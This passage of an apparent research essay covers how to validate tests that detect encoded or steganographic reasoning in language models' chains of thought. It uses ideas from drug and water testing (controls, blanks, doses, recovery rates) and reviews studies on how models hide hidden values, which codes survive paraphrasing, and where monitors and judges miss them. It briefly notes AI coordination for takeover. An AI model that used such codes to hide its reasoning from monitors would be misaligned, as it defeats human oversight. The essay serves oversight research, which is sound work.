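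Part of the reason may be that Liu and colleagues left the codebook in the prompt, with the full list of substitutions and a worked example. They did this both when they sampled chains from an encoding model and when they measured the probability of the answer after the original or reworded chain. After rewording, the model could still consult the list and perhaps work out what a mangled term had stood for. It is also unclear how far the model had learned the code, since it could have been following the instructions in the prompt.

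This limits what the control can validate, to a different degree for each test:

- In the paraphrase-and-retrain test, a base model that also sees the codebook doesn't have to learn the code from the chains. That skips the step that seems most likely to fail with a real code.
- In a comparison of two readers, a Sentinel that sees the whole prompt can look up the code, and the gap may disappear.
- A judge that sees the whole prompt has been told what to look for.

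A tester can hide the codebook from the Sentinel or the judge, but it would still be in the prompt of the model under test. A production model that learned a code in training would not have such a list in its prompt. The prompt also complicates the substantivity score, one of the companion scores. Liu and colleagues changed both the chain and the prompt for this score, using instructions that contain no codebook, so a fall in the answer's probability could come from either change.

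A model with the codebook in its prompt is a fair stand-in for one whose user has told it to write in code. To use it as a control for a learned code, the tester should remove the codebook and confirm that the model still encodes its reasoning and answers correctly before running the test.

For the coin-flip experiment, Anwar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train three small models based on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. One reasoned in plain words, another used one code word for each side of the coin (two in total), and the third used two for each side (four in total). When the four-word model wrote the chains, the normalised gap was 0.92 with the plain-word model as Sentinel, 0.29 with the two-word model, and about zero with the four-word model itself. When the two-word model wrote the chains, the gap with the plain-word Sentinel was 0.70.

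The Sentinel was missing two code words in both the 0.29 and 0.70 gap cases, so the number of unknown words is a poor guide to how opaque a text is. A Sentinel that already tracks the coin in code may more easily guess the other words from context. Testers would have to measure how much each Sentinel can read instead of inferring it from the codebook.

These models' accuracy clearly depends on their chains. The four-word model gained 0.52 in accuracy from them, so it was right at most 48% of the time without them, no better than a coin toss. As with Liu and colleagues' encoders, though, the prompt named the code words while the model was reasoning. The template for answering from a finished chain can also include a note on the chain's style. For encoded chains, this note names code words, so it may have helped the Sentinels too. Training was also somewhat fragile, as the model sometimes collapsed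 into writing only code words, with no reasoning and poor accuracy, until the researchers adjusted the rewards.

The models had to answer immediately from a finished chain, so a Receiver could do well just by translating the last code word. The result therefore shows that the text contains the answer in a form the Sentinel can't read, but not that the model used each coded state to work out the next one, as encoded reasoning requires.

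### Checking that the model uses its code

A good first check is whether the model does better with the code than with no written reasoning. In the clearest success, Schulz and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a packing puzzle that required it to try 24 random selections of items and report the best one within a weight limit. The model also had to track a hidden switch, which each of 24 instructions either flipped or left alone, and record the switch's state in its selections. It got the final state right 92% of the time, compared with 46% without written steps, which is no better than guessing.

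The check only works if the model's accuracy without the code leaves room to improve. On a version of the switch task with ten instructions, GPT-5.5 was right 45 times out of 50 with no written steps. With a code in the formatting of an ordinary answer, it was right in all 49 outputs that passed as innocuous. The difference is statistically significant, but it would be a weak basis for a control because the model is usually right without the code.

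A fair comparison also requires a baseline prompt that explains the task as fully as the encoding prompt does. In 2025, Zolkowski and colleagues reported that GPT-4.5 tracked a hidden state slightly better when they told it to encode its steps (about 75.5% for each of two schemes, against 72.1% without encoding). Schulz and colleagues repeated the experiment with seven models of similar ability, because GPT-4.5 was no longer available. They noticed that the encoding instructions explained the hidden task more fully than the baseline prompt did. Adding the same explanation to the baseline, without asking the models to encode, raised accuracy by 3.6 to 8.3 percentage points in six of the seven models.

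Against this fairer baseline, one of the schemes gave no benefit in any model. The other still helped two models, by 5.3 and 3.7 points in a larger follow-up, but the text contained no working code, since the decoded states were right less often than chance. The benefit also did not come from having more text over which to compute. On the hardest version, one of these models scored 48.6% with a long natural answer and no encoding, 49.9% with the fairer baseline, and 58.3% with the encoding instructions. Schulz and colleagues suspect that trying to encode one step per sentence made the models go through the task step by step, even though they never used the code. Accuracy can therefore rise without encoded reasoning, so the tester should also decode the text and confirm that the hidden values are there.

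The case is stronger if the model can't do the task without writing out intermediate steps. A running sum is a poor choice because the order of addition doesn't matter, so a transformer (the type of network used in language models) can in principle add many inputs in parallel without writing down the subtotals. Coin flips are a poor choice for the same reason, since tracking them amounts to tracking whether a running sum is odd or even.

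Schulz and colleagues therefore also used a shell game. A ball starts under one of five cups, a series of moves rearranges them, and the model has to say where the ball ends up. The moves generate the group $A_5$, and tracking the ball through them is complete for the complexity class $NC^1$. Running sums belong to the class $TC^0$, which also contains whatever a transformer of fixed size can do in one pass. If $TC^0$ is smaller than $NC^1$, as theorists generally believe, no such transformer can follow arbitrarily long games without writing down where the ball is. This result applies only to sufficiently long games, so a large model might still follow ten moves silently.

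The most direct evidence comes from corrupting one encoded value and checking whether the error carries forward. Schulz and colleagues did this 20 times at each of nine positions for eight trained models. Each time, they deleted everything after the altered value and let the model continue. Without corruption, 81–100% of the values were correct, so the models could generally continue their own code.

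Averaged over all positions, seven of the eight came out like this:

| Trained model and hidden task | Possible values | Later values that carry the error forward | Later values that return to the correct sequence | Expected for each from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen models, switch in the packing puzzle | 2 | 84% and 71% | at most 16% and 29% | 50% |
| Inkling-Small, running sum | 3 | 53% | 24% | 33% |
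| Nemotron-3-Super, running sum | 3 | 28% | 43% | 33% |
| Inkling-Small, shell game | 5 | 52% | 20% | 20% |
| gpt-oss-120B, shell game | 5 | 39% | 18% | 20% |
| Nemotron-3-Super, shell game | 5 | 32% | 31% | 20% |

The raw percentages can't be compared without the last column, because a model that wrote random values would carry the error forward half the time on the switch and a fifth of the time in the shell game. Compared with chance, the 39% for gpt-oss-120B is decent evidence that it reads its code, while the 28% for Nemotron-3-Super on the running sum is lower than random guessing would produce.

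The effect of an error also depended strongly on its position, which the average does not show. This was clearest in the eighth model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the running sum. When the error was in the first, second, third or fourth value, only 2.5%, 8%, 19% and 45% of the later values followed it, respectively. When the error came later, 80–95% did. The model could apparently recompute a sum of two or three numbers silently, but not a longer one. Schulz and colleagues put this limit at three to four steps, which is also about the most their unsuccessful models ever managed. A control may therefore not need its code at all if its hidden calculation is no longer than that.

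*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) applies the same kind of intervention to ordinary reasoning and similarly finds that the effect depends on difficulty. Models tend to ignore a corrupted step when the task is easy for them and follow it when the task is hard. A task that is a good control for one model may therefore be too easy for its successor, so researchers would need to repeat the check for each new model.

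Corrupting a value puts the model in a situation that did not occur in its training. The check shows only which source the model follows when its text and its silent calculation disagree, and a model might use both when they agree. Schulz and colleagues call the combined evidence good but not conclusive, which seems right. That evidence is probably enough for a positive control, provided the tester reports the results by position and picks a model that mostly follows the corrupted value.

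### The price of a disguised code

With these checks in hand, Schulz and colleagues could compare how hard it is to make different kinds of encoding model. Their most favourable method was to fine-tune on answers into which a program had already inserted the right code, so the model didn't have to discover anything. They counted the training steps until a model encoded 95% of the hidden values correctly. For undisguised encoded reasoning, every model got there within 200 steps. Hidden messaging took somewhat longer, and steganographic reasoning took much longer or never arrived:

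| Model | Running sum: messaging | Running sum: steganographic reasoning | Shell game: messaging | Shell game: steganographic reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 (20 times) | 700 | not by 1,400 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 (9.7 times) | 500 | 2,300 (4.6 times) |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | not by 10,000 | 800 | 1,900 (2.4 times) |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 (2.7 times) | 300 | 900 (3.0 times) |
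| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | not by 21,000 | 1,900 | not by 19,000 |
| Inkling | 1,000 | not by 2,000 | not tried | not tried |

Only six of the 11 attempts succeeded, and those needed 2.4 to 20 times the messaging budget. The successes follow no obvious pattern. Inkling, the largest model in the group at 975 billion parameters, stayed at chance, although the researchers stopped it after only twice its messaging budget.

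Progress was also uneven. For the first 4,300 steps, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B never got all nine values of a running sum right in the same answer. It still did so in fewer than 10% of answers at around step 9,500, then passed 90% within about 900 more steps. Someone who stopped training at step 9,000 would have had a model that almost never encoded a complete calculation, and might have concluded that it couldn't learn to.

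Average accuracy can make such a model look better than it is. At the end of a reinforcement-learning run with a switch and five instructions, 69% of the encoded values were correct. The model got the first value right but was near chance from the third onwards. Two correct values followed by three guesses would average 70%. Frontier models that received only instructions and examples showed the same pattern on ordinary text, although they could hide a ready-made message almost perfectly at every position. A tester who validated a control by its average accuracy could accept a model that only writes down the few values it can compute silently.

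Schulz and colleagues suggest that reasoning in a disguised code is difficult because the model has to read its last hidden value, work out the next one, encode it and write a sensible sentence about something else, all while producing the same few tokens. They didn't test this explanation directly, but it fits their results on the packing puzzle, the only visible task on which all three of their training and prompting methods produced steganographic reasoning. The puzzle asks for random selections, so the model can choose them to suit the code without making its answer worse.

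On the packing puzzle, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B went from chance to 100% in about 20 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded every correctly encoded value. When only the correct final state was rewarded, the same model learned nothing in 40 steps, but the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B reached 100% by step 30 and encoded all the intermediate values without any reward for doing so. Its encoding was less well disguised, with an average suspiciousness of 5.2 that had fallen to about 4 when training stopped, still above the cut-off of 3. GPT-5.5 was the only one of nine models that could do the puzzle from instructions and examples alone.

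These results suggest that stronger models may need less training to become disguised controls. Schulz and colleagues couldn't afford to train frontier models and would like the companies that own those models to try. A model that already had the ability would presumably need very little training, and Shiromani, in *Detecting Steganographic Reasoning Capability via Transfer Learning Effects*, explores whether transfer between training tasks could reveal that ability.

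### Easy controls and feared codes

The encoding models that are quickest to make thus write conspicuous codes. Examples are the code words of Anwar and colleagues and the codebooks of Liu and colleagues, which a reader can recognize as odd without being able to decode them. Steganographic reasoning would do the most damage to monitoring, but training a control for it may take thousands of steps and still fail. Testers who use whatever control they can get will therefore tend to validate their tests on the codes that are easiest to notice.

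Whatever makes disguised reasoning hard to train on purpose should also make it less likely to develop by accident, and Schulz and colleagues interpret their results that way. This is only limited reassurance, because a company's reinforcement-learning run is far longer than theirs. They also point out that the working records of AI agents contain many arbitrary choices, such as variable names in a program, that could carry a code much as the packing puzzle does.

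Ciphers show the same mismatch. In *All Code, No Thought*, Guo, Sleight and Roger (2026) trained and prompted models to reason in cipher and measured their accuracy on mathematical problems. Accuracy could drop significantly, even in ciphers that the models could translate accurately into English. The exceptions were well-known ciphers such as rot13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet. Models reasoned better in ciphers that were more common in their training text. The ciphers that models reason in best are therefore the ones that another model is most likely to recognise.

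The finding also means that a model's ability to translate a code does not prove that it reasons in that code. A tester who shows that the encoding model can translate its cipher into English still has to run the checks on accuracy and corrupted values. More training data might help a weak encoder, but Guo and colleagues found that the improvement is slow.

Low accuracy also matters because most of these tests look for a loss of performance. Suppose a model solves 80% of a set of problems with plain reasoning, 30% with no reasoning and 40% when it reasons in an unfamiliar cipher. Destroying the cipher should lower its accuracy by only about 10 percentage points, because that is all the cipher added. A test that missed such a small loss could still detect a code that a model used well. Anyone who publishes an encoding model as a control should therefore report all three accuracies.

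The packing puzzle is the best available positive control for steganographic reasoning, because models learn it quickly and there is strong evidence that they use the code. But the paraphrase test may not be able to detect this code. The code lies in which items the model selects, and a faithful paraphrase has to keep those selections because they are the content of the answer. The model could then continue from the paraphrase with its code intact. Schulz and colleagues tested these answers only with a judge, so the obvious next experiment is to run the paraphrase test on them and see whether it misses a code known to be there.

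## Blank samples and false alarms

A test that flags every encoding model might flag all other models too, so testers also have to run it on blanks and count the false alarms.

False alarms affect how much evidence a negative result provides. If a test often flags models that use no code, testers can raise the cut-off until it stops, which makes real codes easier to miss. They can also explain away each positive result. For example, they can attribute a drop in accuracy after rewording to clumsy rewording if nobody has measured how large a drop clumsy rewording causes. A negative result then provides little evidence, because testers would have dismissed a positive one.

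### Specificity in drug testing

A company that wants to sell a medicine in Europe has to show that its laboratory tests are fit for their purpose, and EMA's *ICH Q2(R2) Guideline on validation of analytical procedures* (2023) describes how. (EMA is the European Medicines Agency, and ICH is the international body through which drug regulators agree on shared standards.) Specificity, in this guideline, is a test's ability to pick out one substance without interference from others. For a test that identifies a substance, the company should get:

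- positive results from samples that contain the substance, comparable to those from a reference material
- negative results from samples that don't contain it
- negative results from substances that are closely related or similar in structure.

The company chooses the related substances by judging which could plausibly interfere. If one test can't tell them apart, the guideline recommends combining it with other tests.

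For encoded reasoning, the encoding models provide the positive results. The negative results have to come from models and texts that contain no code but resemble an encoding model in some way that might fool the test. Four kinds of blank cover most of the likely mistakes:

| Blank | What it has in common with an encoding model | False alarm it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| The untouched model, before anyone trains it to encode | Its basic abilities and the tasks | Side effects of the test, such as distraction or lost content |
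| The same model after an equal amount of training without a code | The effects of extra training | Fragility or changes of style that any training might cause |
| A model that reasons silently or explains after the fact | A chain of thought that doesn't show how it got the answer | Mistaking another fault for a code |
| Odd but harmless text | Strange wording or formatting | Mistaking strangeness for a code |

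### Side effects of rewording

Roger saw a 7% drop on MATH just from asking the model to split its thoughts into blocks, which gives an idea of how large the side effects can be. A code in the paragraph breaks could explain the drop, but distraction is much more likely. If Roger had also reworded each block and seen only the combined result, the whole drop might have looked like the loss of a code. A blank should therefore go through the full procedure, and then through the same procedure without the rewording.

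Rewording can also lose content. Anwar and colleagues measured this with 2,000 loan application summaries that contained no code. A model that had learned from ordinary summaries to accept or reject applications made the right decision 69% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 67% after light rewording, with a prompt adapted from Roger's, and to 66% after heavier rewording meant to disrupt formatting, word choice and sentence structure.

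With the heavier rewording, overall accuracy fell by three percentage points, but it rose from 71% to 74% on applications the model should have accepted and fell from 67% to 59% on those it should have rejected. The rewording blurred or dropped exact figures, and in one case it turned annual expenses into monthly ones. The vaguer summaries left out some of the bad news, so the model accepted more applications. A tester who looked only at applications that should have been rejected would have found an eight-point drop, even though the text contained no code.

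Light rewording does less damage but also leaves more codes intact, so testers can't rely on it alone to avoid false alarms. They need to know how large the drop is on blanks with the rewording model and prompt they use.

Style can also cause a false alarm in the paraphrase-and-retrain test. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that small models learned more from model-written chains of thought, even ones that ended in wrong answers, than from correct solutions written by people. Rewording the human solutions to be closer to the models' own style made them much better training material. None of this involves encoded reasoning, so a gap between the two retrained copies could come from style alone.

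Rewording could also make the chains easier to learn from. That improvement could offset the loss of a code, and the two copies would then perform alike. The near-equal accuracies that Roger and Anthropic found suggest that style didn't cause a false alarm in their tests, but they don't rule out two effects that cancelled each other. Running the procedure on chains from a blank would estimate the style effect by itself.

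### Matched training

An encoding model differs from the untouched model both in its code and in its extra training on a narrow set of problems, and that training could make it more sensitive to any change in its text. Liu and colleagues controlled for this by training another copy of the same model on the original, legible chains for the same three tasks, with the same number of examples. If rewording hurts the encoding model and the matched copy equally, the training is probably responsible. In their results, the effect of rewording rose more in the encoding model than in the matched copy, as one would expect from a code.

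The blank model didn't match the encoding model perfectly. Only the encoding model had a codebook in its prompt, and it was harder to train without losing accuracy. These differences may change how a model reacts to any disturbance. A closer blank would have the same long prompt but write in plain words, and testers would stop its training when the two models were about equally accurate.

Schulz and colleagues also used a fairer baseline, which explained the task as fully as the encoding prompt did. With one of the schemes, Qwen3-235B gained 12.1 percentage points over the original baseline but only 4.7 over the fairer one, so more than half of the apparent benefit came from a poorly matched blank.

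Even the remaining 4.7 points were a false alarm. The scheme used the first letters of sentences, and the model wrote about 4.5 sentences with a usable first letter whether it had to track three hidden states or twelve. Answers were no more likely to be right when more of the hidden states decoded correctly. A matched blank removes only the differences the testers thought of, so they still need to check a positive result by looking for the code itself.

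### Silent reasoning and after-the-fact explanations

Liu and colleagues trained models to reason silently or to explain an answer they already had, and these models can serve as blanks. As expected, the silent model depended less than the untouched model on the content of its chain of thought, and the explaining model depended less on having a chain of thought at all. The differences from the matched copy grew during training.

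The paraphrase test measured whether rewording affected these two models. Liu and colleagues expected no effect in the silent model and report that the scores matched this prediction, which is a small success for specificity. They made no prediction for the explaining model, so none of its paraphrase scores could have counted as a false alarm.

The paraphrase score may give a false alarm when the model has the answer in its prompt. Such a model is nearly certain of the answer, and the score exaggerates small changes at that level of certainty, so slight damage from rewording might look like the loss of a code. Using the necessity score as well should prevent this mistake, because the model can give the same answer without any chain of thought.

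An encoding model could also be mistaken for a silent one. On the calendar task, the encoding model's substantivity score moved in the direction expected of silent reasoning and had not moved back by the end of training. Liu and colleagues think longer training might fix this. They compare the patterns by eye and set no cut-off, so we can't tell from their results how often a silent model would be mistaken for an encoding one.

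All three of their scores come from tampering with a chain and measuring the probability of the same answer, so a model that reacts badly to tampering could distort all three. EMA's guideline suggests checking specificity against a second test, ideally one that works on a different principle. Comparing two readers would be a reasonable second test here, since it leaves the chain as the model wrote it.

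### Odd but harmless text

Anwar and colleagues cite work by Schoen and colleagues (2025) and by Jose (2025) that found non-standard language in the chains of thought of frontier reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3. Such language can be harmless, so testers need blank samples that look just as strange but encode no reasoning.

Schulz and colleagues prefixed ordinary answers with code words inspired by some that recur in o3's chains of thought. The words stood for random numbers unrelated to the question. The judge gave these answers an average score of 9.9, which was a success for Schulz and colleagues because they wanted a judge that notices out-of-place material. In a test of encoded reasoning, the same answers would be blanks, since random numbers contain no reasoning, and scoring them this high would be a complete failure.

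Less conspicuous additions also caused false alarms in this sense. When bold, italic and similar formatting carried random values, the judge flagged between 9% and 36% of the texts, depending on its instructions and the kind of text. It flagged the most texts when given the only instructions that mentioned hidden information.

The judge, GPT-5-mini, rarely flagged ordinary text, but the false alarm rate varied with the text's source. It flagged 1–6% of answers taken from existing datasets and at most 0.5% of answers it had written itself. Using only the judge's own answers as blanks would have made the test seem more specific than it was. Blanks should come from the kind of model under test.

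A very low false-alarm rate isn't enough to show that a test works, either. In one experiment, Schulz and colleagues told the judge to look only for a particular calculation. It flagged no ordinary answers, but it also failed to flag 94% of the answers that began with the values written openly as digits.

Failed attempts at encoding could be a useful source of odd text. Karpov found that some models, when asked to hide their reasoning, wrote text that looked steganographic but decoded to nothing coherent, at least under the scheme they were told to use.

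Strange wording can also mislead the paraphrase test. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) points out that a paraphrasing model may lose the meaning of a chain whose language has drifted too far for it to follow, and the model under test would then do worse. This is a false alarm if a more capable reader can follow the text easily, since the paraphrasing model was just too weak. If no other reader can follow it, the text comes close to encoded reasoning, even if nobody meant to hide anything.

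Related fields have had the same problem. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), harmless distractor behaviours caused false alarms in several methods for detecting models that deliberately underperform.

### A signal that any reader can use

Anwar and colleagues' loan-summary model is a more demanding blank sample because the tone of its summaries carries an unstated signal that the model uses. In the training data, the applicant's nationality determines the correct decision, while comparing income with expenses gives the right answer only 70% of the time. Training penalised any mention of nationality in the summary, but the tone helped the model decide correctly about 90% of the time.

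Any capable reader can detect the tone, so a test for private codes should come out negative. It did, with a normalised steganographic gap of −1.

The Sentinel, an untrained copy of the model, was no better than the Receiver at reading the tone, but it started at a lower accuracy and so had more to gain from the summary. The summary raised the Receiver's accuracy by 11 percentage points, and the normalised gap of −1 implies that it raised the Sentinel's by about 22. Both ended at 88%, so the Receiver must have started at about 77% and the Sentinel at about 66%. The same difference in starting points could hide a weak private code, so a tester should look at the separate accuracies as well as the gap.

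Anwar and colleagues also asked both models to name the applicant's nationality. The summary helped neither model, so there was again no positive gap. But this blank is much easier to pass, because a text that doesn't help the Receiver can't give it an advantage over the other model.

This blank may also stop being blank with further training. The loan task comes from earlier work by Farquhar and colleagues. According to Anwar and colleagues, the model in that work first put a signal in the tone, then moved to a private code after much more training. The private code did produce a gap relative to an untrained model, so testers who train a blank further should check it again before they reuse it.

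### Can any blank be certain?

Anwar and colleagues see a circularity in statistical detection that also applies to blanks for any test. Testers need chains of thought without encoded reasoning to show that a test is reliable, but they need a reliable test to find such chains.

A milk laboratory can avoid this circularity by using milk from a cow that has never had the drug. A language model's training history provides less assurance, because a code might develop during training without anyone intending it.

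If the blank has a code that the testers don't suspect, the test would tend to miss codes in other models rather than raise false alarms. In a hypothetical example, rewording distracts any model enough to lower its accuracy by 3 percentage points, and the supposed blank also has a code worth 2 points. Rewording therefore lowers the blank's accuracy by 5 points, and the testers take the whole drop to be the normal side effect. They then train an encoding model from the blank, adding a code worth 10 points, and see a drop of 15, so the test seems to work well. But a production model with the original 2-point code would also drop by 5 points and pass.

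One reply is to compare a model with itself before and after training, as Liu and colleagues do. A code that was already there should affect both measurements and largely cancel out, so the difference shows how the test responds to the code they added. This is mostly enough to validate a test, as long as the new training doesn't change any existing code. It is less useful for a production model, because comparing the model before and after reinforcement learning can show that this stage added no detectable code, but not that the model had none to begin with. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have to assume a reasonably healthy starting model. Theirs was already a reasoning model.

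Matched training has a similar weakness, because the chains for the matched copy must be free of codes. Liu and colleagues used chains that a larger model had verified as leading to the right answer, but a coded chain could pass that check. Using a simple program to write chains from a fixed template would be safer, though the chains would be less like a production model's text.

Comparing two readers requires no reference text, which Anwar and colleagues see as the method's main advantage. It does require a Sentinel that is about as capable as the Receiver and doesn't know the code, and nobody can certify that a model meets both conditions. If both models learned the same code in training, the gap between them would close. The method would also miss a model that acts on the hidden information only later. Anwar and colleagues suggest using human readers as the Sentinel, or models that understand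 about as much as people do. The gap would then measure information that people can't use, which is what matters for oversight.

Even this method needs blanks to measure its false alarms. In another loan experiment by Anwar and colleagues, the code was whether the headings were in capital or lower-case letters. The Receiver was always right and the Sentinel was right 48% of the time, a gap of 52 points. But the Sentinel had scored 68% on ordinary summaries. The coded summaries were longer and more hedged than the ones it had learned from, and it had responded by accepting nearly everything. When it first rewrote each summary in its own style, its accuracy rose to 65% and the gap shrank to about 35 points, so around 17 points of the original gap had come from unfamiliar style. The score on ordinary summaries revealed the problem, but Anwar and colleagues had to assume that those summaries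 contained no code.

A tester who chooses a feature of a text at random, as Roger and Greenblatt did with their opening sentences, can be certain that it carries no encoded reasoning. The same could work for synonyms, list styles or the order of independent steps. But the features left alone could still carry encoded reasoning, and the more features the tester randomises, the less the blank resembles a chain of thought that a model would write.

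## Known doses and recovery rates

An evaluator who wants to add a known amount of encoded reasoning to a sample must first choose a unit, because encoded reasoning can't be weighed like the few nanograms of antibiotic a laboratory might add to milk. The choice matters because two samples can contain equal doses in one unit and very different doses in another, and a test may respond to the dose in only one of those units.

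### Four units for a dose

In this hypothetical example, all the numbers are assumed. A model writes a 2,000-character chain of thought with ten reasoning steps. Four steps are encoded, and each records one of eight possible values, or 3 bits. When the model continues from this transcript, it answers correctly 80% of the time. The testers know the code, so they can replace the encoded values with random ones and leave the rest of the text unchanged. Accuracy then falls to 50%. One in five of the model's transcripts contains encoded steps like these, and the others contain none.

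The last column gives the dose if the model could get the same benefit from a single coded step that records only yes or no.

| Unit | Four coded steps | One coded yes-or-no step |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reasoning steps in code | 40% | 10% |
| Hidden bits per kilobyte | 6 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy that depends on the code | 30 points | 30 points |
| Share of transcripts containing any code | 20% | 20% |

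Published codes differ widely in how much each hidden bit raises accuracy. In the loan experiments of Anwar and colleagues, one hidden bit in the summary, the applicant's nationality, can raise accuracy from about 70% to 100%. The application states the nationality, so this is hidden messaging rather than encoded reasoning, but the gain per bit is calculated the same way. The packing puzzle of Schulz and colleagues needed 24 hidden bits to raise accuracy from 46% to 92%. The loan code thus adds about 30 percentage points per bit, and the packing code adds about two.

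For the paraphrase test, the dose is probably best measured as the accuracy that depends on the code, because the test measures a loss of performance. The testers have to establish this dose without using the test they are validating, or the two numbers would agree by construction. One way is to scramble the coded values directly, which requires knowing the code. The testers cannot set this dose in advance, because it depends on the model, the task and the code together, so they have to train the encoding model first and measure the dose afterwards. The share of steps written in code is easier to control, and it suits a judge better, since a judge responds to how the text looks and not to whether the model needs it.

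The share of transcripts that contain the code describes a batch, and it multiplies the other doses. In the example, destroying a 30-point code in a fifth of the transcripts lowers average accuracy by 6 points, and so would destroying a 6-point code in every transcript. A test that reports only the average can't distinguish these cases, although a strong code that the model uses rarely is probably more worrying. Anyone who publishes a positive control should report both the share of transcripts that contain the code and the code's effect on accuracy in those transcripts.

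### What 3 bits per kilobyte bounds

The best-known figure in hidden bits is Roger and Greenblatt's finding that at most about 3 bits per kilobyte survive paraphrasing. They used several schemes to hide a random message in the answer to an ordinary question, had GPT-3.5-Turbo reword the answer, and tried to read the message back. When GPT-3.5-Turbo could see the question, and so could drop anything irrelevant to it, fewer than 2 bits per answer survived with nearly every scheme. Answers to mathematical questions were about 750 characters long, so 2 bits per answer is roughly 3 bits per kilobyte.

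An answer of about 800 characters contained around 520 bits of free choice between possible wordings, or 650 bits per kilobyte, calculated from the probabilities of Llama 2, the model behind some of the schemes. The information that survived rewording was less than half a percent of that.

The figure is an average, and the way Roger and Greenblatt calculated it shows what the average can hide. They counted how often the whole message came back intact and treated every other attempt as a complete loss. If a long message of $n$ bits comes back intact in a fraction $f$ of the answers, the capacity per answer is approximately

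$$C \approx nf - H(f), \qquad H(f) = -f\log_2 f - (1-f)\log_2(1-f)$$

A scheme with a low density can still occasionally deliver a complete message. For the 30-bit messages in some of the schemes, a capacity of 2 bits means that about 8% of the answers delivered all 30 bits and the rest delivered nothing. In one published example, the rewording model changed nearly every sentence of a short story but kept the invented name of a town, which was the message.

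The figure is a fairly conservative upper bound on what models could do in 2023, because the schemes were programs that could call a language model any number of times, run calculations too long for a model to do silently, and use secrets agreed on beforehand. It applies only if the text does not look suspicious and the rewording model is good enough to follow it. The experiments covered one set of general instructions and one set of mathematical questions. Roger and Greenblatt warn that later models might find codes that people would not think of, and that the method becomes less reliable as the gap between the writing model and the rewording model grows.

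The figure of 3 bits per kilobyte doesn't limit how much a code can help. One hidden bit in a loan summary is worth 30 points, and it stays under that rate if the summary is longer than about 330 characters. The figure also doesn't limit the total number of bits hidden in a long text. In a post about the paper, Roger and Greenblatt consider a rate of 2 bits per kilobyte and a model that can read 100 kilobytes at once. The model could read at most 200 hidden bits at a time, which they consider too few to explain a complicated software exploit. But 200 bits would be enough to record the position of a ball under one of five cups 86 times. Roger and Greenblatt also point out that a single bit may be enough for AI systems to coordinate a sudden takeover.

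They suggest finding out how many bits a dangerous task needs by training models to do it with as little communication as possible. This would also be a good way to choose doses for a validation study, because a test that reliably detects 6 bits per kilobyte is of little use if the tester is worried about a task that needs only 1 bit per kilobyte.

### Readings at known doses

Anwar and colleagues tested the steganographic gap the way chemists check an instrument, by measuring samples of increasing concentration and plotting the readings. They applied the letter cipher to the finished chains of thought described earlier, enciphering each word with a fixed probability that they set at 14 levels from zero to one. They spelled out the numbers beforehand so that the cipher would hide them too. The Receiver, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, was always given the plain text. The Sentinel was either the same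 model or the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

These are some of the gaps, in percentage points of accuracy:

| Words enciphered | Coin flips | School mathematics | Exam questions | School mathematics, weaker Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.2 | −1.0 | 0.3 | −19.1 |
| 10% | 0.0 | 0.4 | 2.5 | −13.1 |
| 25% | 2.3 | 5.2 | 5.2 | −2.5 |
| 50% | 9.7 | 23.9 | 14.4 | 24.6 |
| 70% | 18.1 | 43.1 | 21.9 | 45.0 |
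| 90% | 36.4 | 58.6 | 26.5 | 56.7 |
| 100% | 48.3 | 59.2 | 26.3 | 58.9 |

The gap rises with the dose on all three tasks, which is good evidence that it measures something real, but the rise isn't proportional to the dose. With half of the words in cipher, the gap had reached 20% of its final value on coin flips, 40% on school mathematics and 55% on exam questions. At low doses the Sentinel could probably work out the enciphered words from their context. On two of the tasks the curve flattens because the Sentinel already gets no benefit from the text. Fully enciphered mathematics lowered its accuracy from 32% without any text to 28%. Anwar and colleagues count this as zero benefit because a reader can always ignore a text.

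Antibody tests often have S-shaped curves of this kind. ICH accepts them in drug testing if the laboratory fits a suitable curve and shows that the results are accurate across the range. If the laboratory claims a linear response, ICH recommends measuring at least five concentrations. The school mathematics series shows why three can be too few. Its gaps at 0%, 50% and 100% were −1, 24 and 59 points, which is close to a straight line. Someone who had measured only those three would have expected a gap of 11 or 12 points at 25%, but the actual gap was 5.

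The results for the weaker Sentinel show why a reading at zero dose is useful. Without a chain of thought, it solved 15% of the mathematical problems and the Receiver solved 32%. With a legible chain, it solved 93% and the Receiver 91%. The Sentinel therefore gained 78 points from the chain and the Receiver 59, a gap of −19 points even though none of the text was in cipher. The gap became positive only when between 25% and 30% of the words were in cipher, so a tester who looked for a positive gap would have passed a text with a quarter of its words enciphered.

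Subtracting the zero-dose reading fixes this. At a 25% dose, the corrected gap is 16.6 points, which is easy to detect. But the zero-dose reading has to come from the same task, because the same weak Sentinel had a zero-dose gap of −5.3 points on exam questions and +2.2 on coin flips.

The share of words in cipher is also a poor measure of dose when the important information isn't in the words. Anwar and colleagues enciphered every word in two samples, so the dose was "100% of words" in both, but the gap on school mathematics was only 0.7 points when they left the numbers as digits, compared with 59.2 when they spelled them out.

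### Recovery and detection rate

Recovery is the amount a test measures divided by the amount that testers know to be there. A sample may give some signal before anyone adds anything to it, so a laboratory subtracts that signal first. EPA's *Method 1623.1* (2012), which the US Environmental Protection Agency wrote for finding the parasites *Cryptosporidium* and *Giardia* in water, has the standard formula:

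$$R = 100 \times \frac{N_{\text{spiked}} - N_{\text{unspiked}}}{T}$$

Here $N_{\text{spiked}}$ is the number of parasites the laboratory counts in a water sample after adding $T$ parasites to it, and $N_{\text{unspiked}}$ is the number it counts in a second sample of the same water with none added.

The same formula works for the paraphrase test. Suppose a code accounts for 30 points of a model's accuracy, as measured by scrambling the coded values. If rewording lowers the encoding model's accuracy by 15 points and a matched blank's by 3, the test measures a 12-point loss, so its recovery is 12/30, or 40%. The test misses the other 18 points because parts of the code survive the rewording, or because the rewording model translates them into plain words that the encoding model can still use.

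Detection rate is different from recovery rate. It is the share of positive controls that the test flags, and it depends on a cut-off. A test that consistently recovers only 40% of the dose could still flag every control if blanks rarely lose more than a few points. But if its results vary widely, a test could miss many controls even with perfect average recovery.

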